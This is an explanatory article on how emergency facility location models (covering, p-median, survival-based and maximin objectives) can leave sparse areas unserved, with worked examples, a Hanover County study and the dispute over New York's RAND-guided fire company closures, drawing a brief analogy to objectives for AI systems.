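# Writing fairness into the objectives of optimizing AI systems: lessons from ambulance and fire station location models

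## How location models work and why maximizing coverage leaves some places unserved

An optimizer is a procedure, now almost always a computer program, that searches a set of possible plans for the one with the best score. Its objective is the quantity it maximizes or minimizes. Many objectives are totals, such as parcels delivered, patients treated or questions answered. The plan with the best total can still serve some people very badly, because some people cost more to reach than others, and a limited budget produces a higher total when it is spent on those who cost less. Planners who want to prevent this add a fairness term to the objective or set conditions that every plan must meet.

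People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems face this problem because they, too, direct machines by setting objectives. Planners of ambulance and fire services have worked on it for half a century using location models, which describe mathematically where stations and vehicles could go and what each arrangement would achieve. *Emergency Facility Location Problems in Logistics* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of emergency locations to the 1970s and links its growth to the first moon landing, which encouraged public bodies to try computer models on social problems. New York City's fire, police and health services were eager to take part. One early study it describes helped a fire department close badly placed stations, saving the department $2.8 million over six years.

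### What a location model decides

The planner first divides the service area into small zones and uses past records to count the emergency calls in each. The planner then lists the candidate stations, where a vehicle could wait, and works out the distance or driving time from each station to every zone. The remaining decisions are which stations to use and, in some models, how many vehicles to keep at each. An acceptable plan must meet every constraint, such as a limit of five ambulances. The objective is the measure used to rank the acceptable plans.

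Most emergency models count a zone as covered if a vehicle can reach it within a fixed time, and they measure coverage as the share of all calls that come from covered zones. Chanta (2011), in *Improving Quality of Service in EMS Systems by Reducing Disparities*, gives 8 minutes 59 seconds as the most widely used limit for ambulances in urban areas. Uncovered zones still get help. As Daskin (2008) points out in *What You Should Know About Location Modeling*, a fire engine will come to a house more than ten minutes from the nearest station, but it will arrive late.

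Let $i$ be a zone and $j$ a candidate station. Zone $i$ has $h_i$ calls, and $N_i$ is the set of stations close enough to cover it. The variable $x_j$ equals 1 if the planner opens station $j$ and 0 if not.

### Four standard objectives

The oldest of the covering models, set covering, asks for the fewest stations that leave nobody out. Hakimi (1965), in *Optimum Distribution of Switching Centers in a Communication Network*, had posed a version of the question for highways: how few policemen can patrol a road network if no one may be farther than a given distance from one of them? Toregas, Swain and colleagues (1971), in *The Location of Emergency Service Facilities*, turned it into a model for emergency stations, with one constraint for each place that needs cover:

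$$\text{minimize } \sum_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in N_i} x_j \ge 1 \ \text{ for every zone } i$$

This formula doesn't include the number of calls, $h_i$, so the model requires a station within reach of a hamlet with one call a year, just as it does for a city centre. Meeting that requirement takes many stations. Daskin tested the model on the 500 most populous counties of the contiguous United States, with a coverage distance of 300 miles. Seven well-chosen sites covered 88.3% of the population, but covering everyone took 14. Daskin calls this typical of real data, where half the sites needed for full coverage usually reach 80% to 90% of demand.

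Few public services can pay for the second half. Church and ReVelle (1974), in *The Maximal Covering Location Problem*, started from a decision maker in this position, who has too few facilities to cover everyone and so tries to leave as few people as possible outside the limit. They were frank that this is a "surrogate" for what the public wants. A company can at least estimate the costs that it wants to minimize, they argued, while the aims of a public service resist measurement. Their maximal covering model fixes the number of stations at $p$ and maximizes the number of people covered, or the number of calls in most ambulance versions:

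$$\text{maximize } \sum_i h_i y_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i \le \sum_{j \in N_i} x_j \ \text{ for every zone } i, \quad \sum_j x_j = p$$

Here $y_i$ equals 1 if zone $i$ is within reach of an open station, and the first constraint prevents a zone from being counted as covered when no open station can reach it. Unlike set covering, which requires every zone to be covered, this model only adds each covered zone's contribution to a sum, so the optimizer can leave a zone uncovered if that produces a higher total.

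The p-median model drops the time limit and counts every mile. It goes back to Hakimi (1964), in *Optimum Locations of Switching Centers and the Absolute Centers and Medians of a Graph*, which dealt with a single facility; the 1965 paper extended the idea to several. With $d_{ij}$ for the distance from station $j$ to zone $i$, and $z_{ij}$ equal to 1 if station $j$ serves zone $i$, the objective is

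$$\text{minimize } \sum_i \sum_j h_i\, d_{ij}\, z_{ij}$$

The planner may open only $p$ stations and must assign each zone to one of them. Since the total number of calls does not change, the plan with the smallest total distance over all calls also has the smallest average distance per call.

All these models assume that a vehicle is free when the call comes. Daskin (1983), in *A Maximum Expected Covering Location Model*, allowed for the chance that every vehicle within reach is already out on another call. Suppose that each vehicle is busy a fraction $q$ of the time. One vehicle within reach answers a call with probability $1-q$. A second vehicle helps only when the first is busy and it is free itself, so it adds $q(1-q)$, and the $k$-th vehicle adds $(1-q)q^{k-1}$. The objective is the expected number of calls that a vehicle can answer in time:

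$$\text{maximize } \sum_i \sum_k h_i\,(1-q)\,q^{k-1}\, y_{ik}$$

where $y_{ik}$ equals 1 if zone $i$ has at least $k$ vehicles within reach. The formula treats vehicles as equally busy and independent of one another, a simplification that Batta and colleagues (1989), in *The Maximal Expected Covering Location Problem*, tried to relax.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Ambulance Routing and Location Problems* (Tassone and Choudhury, 2020) describes the 1974 model as the foundation for most ambulance location models. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) uses it to assign ambulances to their home stations, weighting each region by its share of emergencies, and notes that Daskin's 1983 model gives similar results. The stated purpose of this step is to allocate the ambulances "fairly", but the model has no fairness term and is fair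 only in the sense that it counts every call equally.

### Three places and four plans

A small example shows what such an objective leads a planner to choose. In an imaginary district with three zones, 80 of every 100 emergency calls come from City, 15 from Town and 5 from Village. The planner can choose among four plans, P1 to P4, with different response times. A zone is covered if its response time is 9 minutes or less.

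| Plan | City (80 calls) | Town (15 calls) | Village (5 calls) | Calls covered | Mean time per call | Worst time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 5 min | 8 min | 25 min | 95 | 6.45 min | 25 min |
| P2 | 6 min | 11 min | 18 min | 80 | 7.35 min | 18 min |
| P3 | 10 min | 12 min | 12 min | 0 | 10.4 min | 12 min |
| P4 | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min | 0 | 15 min | 15 min |

P1 maximizes coverage, reaching 95 of 100 calls within the time limit, and also gives the lowest average response time. Moving from P1 to P2 would get help to Village 7 minutes sooner, saving 35 minutes over its 5 calls. But it would add 1 minute to each of City's 80 calls and 3 minutes to each of Town's 15, a total of 125 minutes. Because City has 16 times as many calls as Village, one minute in City affects the average as much as 16 minutes in Village.

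P3 scores zero on coverage, the same as P4, although it misses the limit in City by only one minute and gives Village its best time in the table. With a 12-minute limit, P3 would cover all 100 calls and rank first, while P1 and P2 would cover 95 each. The planner's choice of limit, though it looks like a technical setting, here determines which places come first. The limit also removes any reward for partial improvement. Under P1, the score would still be 95 if Village waited 10 minutes or 60 instead of 25.

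P4 is the only plan that treats the three places identically, but it is a bad plan because P3 is faster everywhere, by 5 minutes in City and 3 minutes in Town and Village. P4 is therefore dominated, meaning that another available plan is better for some zones and worse for none. Choosing plans by a total would never lead to P4 when P3 is available, but choosing by some measures of equality would.

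### Why the vehicles go where the calls are

The weight $h_i$ and the fixed reach of a station together favor dense areas, even though none of the four formulas has a term for population density or for whether a place is urban or rural.

The "greedy" procedure that Church and ReVelle tested as a quick approximation is the simplest way to see why maximizing coverage leaves some places unserved. It opens the site that covers the most people, then the site that covers the most of the people who remain, and continues until the facilities run out. Every station has the same reach, so the procedure ranks sites only by how many uncovered people live within that reach, and the densest area comes first. A sparsely populated area gets a station only when no other site would cover more uncovered people, and if the budget runs out before then, it gets none. An exact solver may choose a different combination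 of sites, but it adds up the same population counts.

Church and ReVelle tested their model on a network of 55 places with 640 people. A single facility could generally cover the network's one very dense area, and this first facility provided the largest share of the coverage in any solution. With five facilities, the best plan put 609 people within the desired distance of 10 units. It left 19 people between 10 and 15 units away and 12 people, spread over four places, beyond 15. To address this, Church and ReVelle proposed in the same paper a second, longer distance limit that nobody may fall outside, an early form of what later sections call a coverage floor.

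Allowing for busy vehicles can strengthen the pull, because a second ambulance in a crowded place may now be worth more than a first one elsewhere. Take the calls from the example, and suppose for this calculation that City, Town and Village each have a station that covers only its own calls, and that every vehicle is busy 30% of the time. Daskin's formula then gives the following gains in expected calls covered, out of 100:

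| | First vehicle | Second vehicle | Third vehicle | Fourth vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 56.0 | 16.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Town | 10.5 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Village | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The optimizer places each ambulance where it adds the most expected coverage. The first goes to City, and so does the second, because a second vehicle there adds 16.8 calls, compared with 10.5 for Town's first. Town gets the third. The fourth goes to City again, because a third vehicle there adds 5.0 calls, while Village's first would add only 3.5. Village gets an ambulance only if there is a fifth. With four ambulances, moving City's third to Village would lose about 1.5 expected calls in every 100. That loss is small, but a model that only maximizes coverage will not accept it.

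How strongly an objective favors sites in big cities depends on how it treats distance. Daskin compared the best ten sites for the 500 counties under different objectives, ranking the counties by population with Los Angeles County as number 1. The p-median sites, which minimize the average distance weighted by population, had an average rank of 138 and included Los Angeles. The maximal covering sites averaged 240. A covering site only has to be within 300 miles of many people, so it can be in a less populous county, and the covering solution used Tulare County, California, number 159. The p-center model, which minimizes the longest distance and in Daskin's version ignores population, averaged 328. In this comparison, the p-median objective favored big cities more than the covering objective did, although both weight their results by population.

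### Hanover County, Virginia

Chanta's study applies the same arithmetic to real records from Hanover County, which covers 474 square miles, about 70% of them rural, and had nearly 100,000 inhabitants. Its Fire/EMS department received 1,711 life-threatening calls in 2007. Chanta divided the county into 175 zones and kept the 122 that had at least one call that year. The other 53 would have had a weight of zero, so covering them would not have improved the coverage score, even if people there needed an ambulance in 2008. Ambulances could wait at any of 16 existing stations, 6 urban and 10 rural, with at most two at each. A zone counted as covered if an ambulance was stationed within 4 miles, roughly the distance it can drive in 9 minutes.

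The objective was expected coverage, corrected because ambulances do not become busy independently of one another. At peak hours the county had 1.2 calls an hour, and each call occupied an ambulance for 74 minutes on average. That workload would keep about one and a half ambulances constantly busy, so in a fleet of five each vehicle is busy just under 30% of the time.

With five ambulances, the best plan puts two at each of two urban stations, the maximum allowed, and one at a rural station. Chanta notes that even this rural station is near an urban area. The plan covers an expected 1,260.3 calls, or 73.66% of the total. It leaves 69 of the 122 zones uncovered, 63 of them rural. The uncovered zones are on average 20 miles from the nearest station with an ambulance, and the farthest is 36 miles away.

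The plan's coverage looks very different when counted by zones rather than by calls. The uncovered zones make up 57% of all zones but produced only 296 calls, about 17% of the total. That is roughly 4 calls per zone in the year, against 27 in the average covered zone. At 73.66% coverage, the plan misses about 451 calls. Of these, 296 come from the 69 uncovered zones, where every call is outside the limit because no ambulance is within reach. The other 155 or so come from covered zones at times when the nearby ambulances are out.

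Adding ambulances raises coverage, but remote places still get them last. A sixth ambulance raises expected coverage to 79.78%, and a tenth raises it to 92.89%. The most isolated station in the county gets its first ambulance only when the fleet reaches twelve, by which time the plan already covers 95.65% of calls. Chanta concludes that covering models tend to keep concentrating ambulances in urban areas as fleets grow. The gap narrows once there are enough vehicles for every region, so the choice of objective matters most when the fleet is small.

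### Beyond ambulances

The same argument applies outside emergency services wherever an objective counts the people served, the budget is too small to serve everyone, and some people add less to the total for the resources they require. A program that schedules caseworkers to close as many cases as possible meets these conditions, and so does an AI system scored on the number of users it satisfies. Difficult cases and unusual requests are then in the same position as Village, and the optimizer can leave them unserved even if there is no prejudice in its data or error in its code.

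Total coverage also doesn't show who gets the late ambulances. Coverage of 95 calls out of 100 could mean that every caller faces a 5% risk of a late ambulance, or that 95 callers face no risk and the ambulance to Village is late every time.

A better optimizer does not help either. A human planner might keep an ambulance in Village out of habit or because a councillor lives there, and a crude search procedure might leave one there by accident, but an exact solver moves it to City to gain 1.5 calls. Whoever writes the objective and constraints has to fix this, and first needs to decide what the plan should distribute fairly and among whom.

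## Deciding what should be fair, and between whom

The planner in the example could treat City, Town and Village equally by stationing the same number of ambulances in each place, aiming for the same response time everywhere, or trying to reach the same share of each place's calls within the limit. These aims conflict. With one ambulance in each place, City's crew would have 16 times as many calls as Village's, and City's only ambulance would often be out when someone called.

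*On Equity in Providing Public Services* (Savas, 1978) sets out four principles of fairness: equal payments, equal outputs, equal inputs and equal satisfaction of demand. In an ambulance service, payments are the taxes or fees that residents pay, inputs are the vehicles and crews, and outputs are results such as response times. Satisfaction of demand is how fully people get the service they ask for, which a planner could measure by coverage. Savas applied the principles to municipal services and found that they lead to inconsistent formulas because they reflect different values. Savas concluded that choosing between those values is a political matter.

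Service can also be bad under each kind of equality. P4 has equal outputs but serves people badly. P3 and P4 each satisfy demand equally, because neither reaches anyone within 9 minutes.

Vernez (1978), in *Notes on alternative conceptions of equity*, gives a different list of principles for the same kind of decision: utilitarianism, needs, egalitarianism, contentment with one's share, and the maximin criterion, which favors the worst-off. Savas's principles mostly concern what to compare, while most of Vernez's concern how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The formulas in later sections weigh these gains and losses, but a planner must decide what to compare before using any of them. Many planners simply use whatever the service already records.

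### From coverage to survival

Ambulance services usually record response times and report coverage, the share of calls they reach within a time limit. Under the usual urban limit, a call that an ambulance reaches in 8 minutes 59 seconds counts as covered and one that it reaches a second later does not, although no patient's chances change that sharply in one second.

Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, proposed to remove this cliff by measuring what the service is for. They took the real objective to be the number of patients who survive, and coverage to be a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for it. A survival function gives the probability that a patient survives for each response time. They worked with cardiac arrests outside hospital, where doctors had studied the effect of delay most closely. One of the four functions they compared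 comes from Ontario data, with $t$ as the response time in minutes:

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.679 + 0.262\,t}}$$

It gives a 34% chance of survival if help is there at once, 12% after 5 minutes, 4.6% after 9 and 3.6% after 10. To use it in a location model, the planner replaces the yes-or-no variable for coverage with the survival probability. With $t_{ij}$ for the response time from station $j$ to zone $i$, and $z_{ij}$ as in the p-median model, the objective becomes the expected number of survivors:

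$$\text{maximize } \sum_i \sum_j h_i\, s(t_{ij})\, z_{ij}$$

If all 100 calls in the running example were cardiac arrests, the Ontario function would give these results:

| Plan | Survival in City | Survival in Town | Survival in Village | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 12.0% | 5.9% | 0.07% | 10.5 |
| P2 | 9.5% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 8.1 |
| P3 | 3.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.3 |
| P4 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |

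The new objective distinguishes P3 from P4, which both scored zero under coverage. However, it does nothing for Village, and in one respect it makes Village's position worse. Measured in minutes, Village's gain from a move from P1 to P2 offsets 28% of what City and Town lose. Measured in expected survivors, it offsets less than 1%, because the curve is almost flat beyond 15 minutes, so cutting a wait from 25 minutes to 18 saves hardly anyone.

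Erkut and colleagues' own illustration has the same property. Two towns lie 18 minutes apart, one with ten calls and the other with one. A covering model with a 9-minute limit puts the station halfway between them, where it covers both. Maximizing survival puts it in the larger town. With the very steep survival curve they chose for this example, that multiplies the expected number of survivors by more than 7,000, but the caller in the smaller town is now 18 minutes from the station and has practically no chance of surviving.

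Their test on real data used 180 demand points and 16 candidate stations in Edmonton, Canada. Plans that maximized coverage had up to 7.7% fewer expected survivors than the best possible plan, and plans that minimized average distance had up to 23.5% fewer. Under the covering model, going from eight stations to nine even reduced the expected number of survivors. This can happen when the optimizer lengthens short trips to bring more distant areas just inside the limit, where survival is already low. The exact survival curve mattered little, since two others, one of them half as high, led to the same stations for every number of stations from 1 to 16.

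The medical evidence covers only some ambulance calls. In Calgary in 2004, calls about chest pain, cardiac arrest and other heart problems made up 17.4% of the highest-priority calls. Erkut and colleagues argue that speed also matters for most of the other highest-priority calls, including breathing problems and traffic accidents, but they had no comparable curves for these.

Chanta tried the same replacement in Hanover County, using an objective that minimizes envy. Envy is the sum, over all pairs of zones, of how much worse one zone is served than the other, weighted by calls. For fleets of five to ten ambulances, measuring envy in survival rather than distance raised the expected number of survivors per 1,711 calls from 540 to 548 on average. With three other ways of weighting the backup stations, the gain was between 1 and 6 survivors. The calculation applies a survival curve for cardiac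 arrest to every life-threatening call, so the difference is more informative than the totals.

Switching from distance to survival changed nothing for two other objectives. Survival always falls as distance grows, so the farthest zone also has the lowest survival, and optimizing for that zone gives the same stations either way. A limit on response time is equivalent to a minimum chance of survival, so the maximal covering model's solution also stays the same. Replacing the proxy therefore matters when an objective adds up outcomes or measures the gaps between them. When an objective only ranks zones or checks them against a limit, better data won't change the plans unless the formula changes too.

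### Zones, callers and groups

The planner must also choose the units of comparison. In the running example, P1 has the lowest average time when every call counts equally. If every zone counts equally instead, P3 has the lowest average at 11.3 minutes, compared with 11.7 for P2, 12.7 for P1 and 15 for P4. Neither calculation includes a fairness term, but counting by zone gives each call from Village the weight of 16 calls from City.

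Chanta's results show how much this can matter in a real county. With five ambulances, the maximal covering model put 1,559 of the 1,711 calls within reach of a station. A model that minimized the Gini coefficient of distance, a common measure of inequality, put only 776 within reach. It also produced nearly twice as much call-weighted envy as the covering model, 146 against 79. Chanta suggests this happened because the Gini model counted every zone equally, regardless of how many calls came from it. A planner who cares about callers can therefore get a less equal result from an equality measure that counts zones than from a model with no equality measure.

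Many services compare groups of places rather than single zones. According to Erkut and colleagues, the most common North American standards at the time were to reach 90% of calls within 9 minutes in urban areas, 15 in rural areas and 30 in wilderness. The United Kingdom required 75% within 8 minutes everywhere, plus 95% within 14 minutes in urban areas and 19 in rural ones. Separate standards make access openly unequal. Erkut and colleagues note that equal access implies putting different values on lives in different places, even though a uniform standard looks fairer, because saving a life can cost much more in a sparsely populated area. A rural resident could answer that the same taxes should buy the same chance of survival. In Savas's terms, that resident is asking for equal outputs in return for equal payments, while the service is closer to equalizing what it spends per life saved.

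Social groups are harder to handle because they rarely match the zones in a location model. Poor and rich households may share a zone, and a good average for the zone can hide a bad result for one group. Measured fairness also depends on where the zone boundaries are, so a planner can make a plan look fair by redrawing them.

### Choosing a measure of equality

Even after settling the outcome and the units, a planner has many formulas to choose from. In *Equity measurement in facility location analysis*, Marsh and Schilling (1994) collected some twenty measures from the literature, put them in a common notation and discussed ways to select one. They found little agreement on how to measure equity and, apart from some recent work, few attempts to compare the alternatives. In their framework, the planner compares the effects of a siting decision, good or bad, on different groups, and equality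 means that each group gets an equal share. The planner must therefore list the groups and define the effect before applying any formula.

Marsh and Schilling, and later researchers, also proposed properties that a good measure should have. Barbati and Piccolo (2016), in *Equality measures properties for location problems*, give simplicity, impartiality and invariance as typical ones. An impartial measure gives the same score if two units swap places. If the units are zones, 5 minutes for City and 25 for Village is as unequal as 25 for City and 5 for Village, although the swap would raise the average wait per call in P1 from 6.45 minutes to 21.45. If the units are callers, the two cases differ. It is therefore reasonable to require impartiality only after the planner has chosen the right units.

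Invariance to scale means that the score stays the same when every time is multiplied by the same number. This is convenient for converting minutes to seconds, but it also means that doubling everyone's wait leaves the score unchanged. Barbati and Piccolo object that most of these properties describe only the formula, not what an optimizer will do with it.

Barbati and Bruno, in *Exploring similarities in discrete facility location models with equality measures*, generated 100 random maps with ten demand points and ten candidate sites, and found the best two sites under each of 13 measures. Minimizing the longest distance and minimizing the Gini coefficient led to the same pair of sites in only 15 maps. Minimizing the sum of the differences in distance between all pairs of demand points led to the same sites as minimizing the variance in 87 maps, but the same sites as minimizing the Gini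 coefficient in only 44, although the Gini coefficient is essentially that sum divided by the average distance. The division changes the choice because an optimizer can lower the Gini coefficient by raising the average distance. Two planners who both say they are minimizing inequality may therefore choose different sites.

Researchers had not settled on a standard measure of fairness by the 2010s. Leclerc, McLay and Mayorga (2012), in *Modeling Equity for Allocating Public Resources*, describe the measures in use as often ad hoc and find no accepted process for choosing one. A planner therefore has to justify the measure by the case at hand. New York's fire department is the best-known example of how badly people can disagree about this choice.

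### Evening out response times in New York

Fire alarms in New York rose from 69,000 in 1956 to 240,000 in 1969, according to a White House memo quoted in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017). From 1968 the fire department worked on the problem with the New York City-RAND Institute, an offshoot of the research organization RAND. According to the project's own account, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975), the first large changes came in November 1972, when the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies, each a crew with its engine or ladder truck, and permanently relocated seven others. In areas with many fires, the city also began sending fewer companies to alarms that seemed less serious. The account reports savings of more than $5 million a year, less work for the companies and "a more equitable distribution" of them across the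 city.

The equity claim rested on predicted travel times. The formula, as Wallace and Wallace describe it, is

$$T_i = k\sqrt{\frac{A_i}{C_i - U_i}}$$

where $T_i$ is the average time for a company to reach an alarm in area $i$, $A_i$ is the size of the area, $C_i$ is the number of companies stationed there, $U_i$ is the number unavailable at a given moment, and $k$ depends on driving speed. The square root is there because distance grows more slowly than area. If each available company has four times as much ground to cover, its average trip is about twice as long. The summary of RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) lists matching inputs: the region's area, its companies, its alarm rate and the total service time per alarm.

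The analysts sorted neighborhoods into seven hazard classes, from valuable commercial districts to streets of one- and two-story frame houses, and compared predicted response times within each class. An area with faster times than its class average could lose a fire company. Thomson (2012), in the trade journal *Fire Engineering*, quotes RAND's 1975 reasoning that the city could close a company there and leave response times "as good as or better than other regions of the same hazard."

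A hypothetical example shows why this rule leads to closures where there are many fires. Two areas have the same size and hazard class, but the busy one has three times as many alarms as the quiet one. The busy area has 12 companies, of which 3 are out at any moment, and the quiet area has 5, of which 1 is out. The predicted times are 2 minutes in the busy area and 3 minutes in the quiet one, and the city must close three companies.

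| | Companies in busy area | Companies in quiet area | Time in busy area | Time in quiet area | Average per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 12 | 5 | 2.00 min | 3.00 min | 2.25 min |
| Equal times | 8 | 6 | 2.68 min | 2.68 min | 2.68 min |
| Lowest average per alarm | 10 | 4 | 2.27 min | 3.46 min | 2.57 min |

Equalizing the times takes four companies from the busy area, closing three and moving the fourth to the quiet area. A company in the busy area then answers 125% more alarms than one in the quiet area, up from 25% more. Minimizing the average time per alarm would take only two companies from the busy area. The formula accounts for alarms through the number of companies that are out, but the comparison between areas gives each area equal weight, however many fires it has.

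In New York, areas with fast response and areas with heavy losses were, in Thomson's words, "one and the same." Thomson explains that in good years the city adds companies where there are many fires, which lowers response times there. When money is short, it targets the same areas for cuts because their response times are low.

### The Wallaces' critique

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, two epidemiologists, have campaigned against the RAND models since the 1970s. Their main objection is that RAND's staff chose early in the project to judge the service by average response times and availability instead of by deaths, injuries and fire damage. The predicted response time also ended at the street alarm box. From there, crews could need another two to ten minutes to get water on the fire, and longer in a crowded tenement than in a single-family house. Fires with equal response times to the alarm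 box could therefore cause very unequal losses.

The RAND team stated this assumption openly. In a 1975 passage quoted by Thomson, they presumed that faster response would save lives and property "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown." Wallace and Wallace also quote an internal memo from 1972 or 1973 in which Edward Ignall of the RAND team asked what a minute of response time was worth and proposed comparing fire damage with distance in the department's records. They take the memo as proof that RAND knew its method was unsound. The memo also lists practical obstacles, such as the absence of recorded response times and of any good measure of how far a fire had spread when the first company arrived. Fire planners in 1972 had no research comparable to the medical literature from which to take a survival function.

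The Wallaces also objected to the choice of comparison groups. They point out that Riverdale in the Bronx shared a hazard class with East Flatbush in Brooklyn and Astoria in Queens, although their housing, population density and special hazards differed. If a class mixes safe and dangerous neighborhoods, equal response times within it don't show that those neighborhoods are equally protected. The areas were also large and varied, so an average could hide the blocks where fires were most frequent.

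They also describe the travel data as thin. For a second model, used to choose individual firehouses to close, RAND timed about 2,000 responses by 15 units. Eleven of those units were in Lower Manhattan, none was in the Bronx, and none was an engine. RAND stated in its 1974 summary that its travel-time model had been validated in New York. In a critique that Thomson quotes, the Wallaces reply that the only validation was a comparison with a simulation model.

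Finally, the Wallaces object that the rule worsened service in the better-served areas instead of improving it in the others, a problem called levelling down that a later section discusses. This objection does not apply to every change, since some companies were relocated to areas with slow response, but disbanding a company helps other areas only through the money saved. The Wallaces write that the companies lost in 1972 had served poor, overcrowded minority districts with many fires, such as Brownsville and the South Bronx. They argue that the cuts set off an epidemic of building fires and sped up the abandonment of housing.

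### What is documented and what remains in dispute

The RAND researchers' 1980 *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* objects that the Wallaces' critique repeated allegations they had made for more than three years, and that its pretext was a paper by Jan Chaiken that barely mentioned New York. The complaint about the occasion is fair, but it has no bearing on whether travel time was a good proxy.

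Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe defends the fire department more fully in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, a rebuttal of Flood's book, which blames the department's chief, John O'Hagan, for the destruction. Wolfe knew O'Hagan personally and is openly partisan, but gives detailed figures. Both sides agree that the 1972 changes happened and that response time was used to guide them. Wolfe accepts that in 1972 and 1974 the city disbanded seven backup companies that had relieved overextended units (three in the Bronx, two in Brooklyn and two in Manhattan). She says five others on Flood's list of closures had only moved or changed form within their boroughs.

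The totals differ partly because the two sides count different units over different years. Thomson reports the Wallaces' figure of 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. Wolfe counts 28 disbanded between 1965 and 1977, leaving out special units, and finds that the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five over those years. That period includes the late 1960s, when the city opened companies in busy districts, so the Bronx could have had a net gain since 1965 and still have lost companies after 1972. A total for the whole Bronx also shows little about the South Bronx. The choice of units and dates affected the cuts, and it affects histories of them in much the same way.

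The models' influence on the closures is harder to establish. Wallace and Wallace call the travel-time model the "sole basis" for the cuts of November 1972 and say that both rounds in 1974 also relied on it alone. RAND's 1974 summary says that recent changes "were based partially on this analysis." Wolfe insists that RAND was "not in the room" when the department decided, and points to court records from 1972 and 1974 in which officials gave their reasons. RAND's wording is the strongest evidence, because it dates from the time and RAND had little reason to understate its influence in a publication promoting the model. The wording supports a partial role for the models up to 1974.

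The evidence is weaker for the closures from 1975 onward. The Wallaces say the department used the travel-time model to pick the areas and the second model to pick the firehouse in each whose removal would leave the lowest average travel time. But New York was then in a fiscal crisis, and by Wolfe's figures the department lost 19% of its workforce and 7% of its companies. The crisis explains why the city cut the service at all, so the models could at most have influenced where the cuts fell.

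The closures' effect on fires is the most contested point. Wolfe attributes the fires to social upheaval beyond the department's control and notes that fire deaths fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975. That comparison cannot show that the cuts did no harm, because deaths might have fallen further without them and the count leaves out destroyed homes. Wallace and Wallace date the start of the contagious spread of fires to 1968, four years before the first closures, so the closures cannot have started it, though they may have made it worse. Measuring any such effect would require comparing neighborhoods that lost companies with similar ones that kept them.

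The pattern returned long after the RAND project. Thomson mapped the six companies that New York closed in 2003 and the 20 that the department proposed to close in 2011 against more than 21,000 serious fires between 2002 and 2010. Twenty-one of these 26 companies were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. Average response time was again among the department's criteria in 2011. In census tracts with an above-average number of serious fires, 22% of residents lived in poverty, compared with 14% elsewhere. Thomson proposes reordering the criteria so that the department first protects companies where fires happen and only then looks at where response is slow.

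## Protecting the worst-served: maximin and leximin

After deciding what to compare, and between whom, a planner has to express that choice as a formula. The most direct way to protect a place like Village is to judge each plan only by its worst-served zone. This rule is called maximin, short for maximizing the minimum. When the measure is a response time or a distance, where lower is better, the planner minimizes the longest one instead.

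In the running example, the longest waits are 25 minutes under P1, 18 under P2, 12 under P3 and 15 under P4, so maximin picks P3. Compared with P1, which maximizes coverage, P3 cuts Village's wait from 25 minutes to 12. But City's wait doubles from 5 minutes to 10, Town's rises from 8 to 12, and the mean per call rises from 6.45 to 10.4. Over 100 calls, callers in Village save a total of 65 minutes, while those in City and Town lose 460. If every call were a cardiac arrest, the Ontario survival curve would imply about 0.1 more expected survivors in Village and about 7.3 fewer in City and Town.

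### The p-center model

The p-center model applies maximin to the choice of station sites. With $D$ for the longest distance between any zone and the station that serves it, and the other symbols as before, the planner solves

$$\text{minimize } D \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j d_{ij} z_{ij} \le D \ \text{ and } \ \sum_j z_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for every zone } i, \quad z_{ij} \le x_j, \quad \sum_j x_j = p$$

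The first constraint keeps every zone's distance at or below $D$, so the optimizer can lower $D$ only by bringing the farthest zone closer. The remaining constraints are those of the p-median model. The number of calls, $h_i$, does not appear in the objective or the constraints. In *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2021) handle any maximin objective the same way, by adding one variable, requiring it to be no higher than anyone's benefit, and maximizing it. The model stays linear if its other parts are linear.

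According to Ales, Duran-Mateluna and Elloumi (2024), in *A rounding and clustering-based exact algorithm for the p-center problem*, a standard solver that works directly on such a formulation of the p-center problem can't handle several thousand clients and sites in reasonable time. A better method dates from 1970 and uses the fact that the best $D$ must equal one of the distances between a zone and a candidate station. The solver sorts these distances, takes the middle one, and uses the set covering model to find the fewest stations that put every zone within that distance. If $p$ or fewer stations are enough, it tries a shorter distance. Otherwise, it tries a longer one. Hanover County's 122 zones and 16 stations give at most 1,952 distances, and each trial halves the list, so about 11 set covering problems are enough.

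Ales and colleagues tested a faster version on problems with up to 1.9 million clients and sites. Their algorithm rounds the distances coarsely at first, which leaves fewer values to try, and starts with a small sample of clients. It finds the best sites for the sample, checks whether any client outside the sample is farther away than $D$, adds some of those clients and repeats. The sampling works because only the farthest clients affect the answer. Removing most of the others, or multiplying their number by a hundred, would not change the best plan. This insensitivity makes computation easier, but most objections to maximin also stem from it.

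### Rawls and the least advantaged

Maximin owes much of its standing as a fairness principle to the philosopher John Rawls. His difference principle holds that social and economic inequalities should be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. Rawls imagined people agreeing on the structure of their society before they know their own place in it. As Chen and Hooker summarize the argument, a person can rationally accept the risk of ending up at the bottom only if the people at the bottom would be worse off under any other structure.

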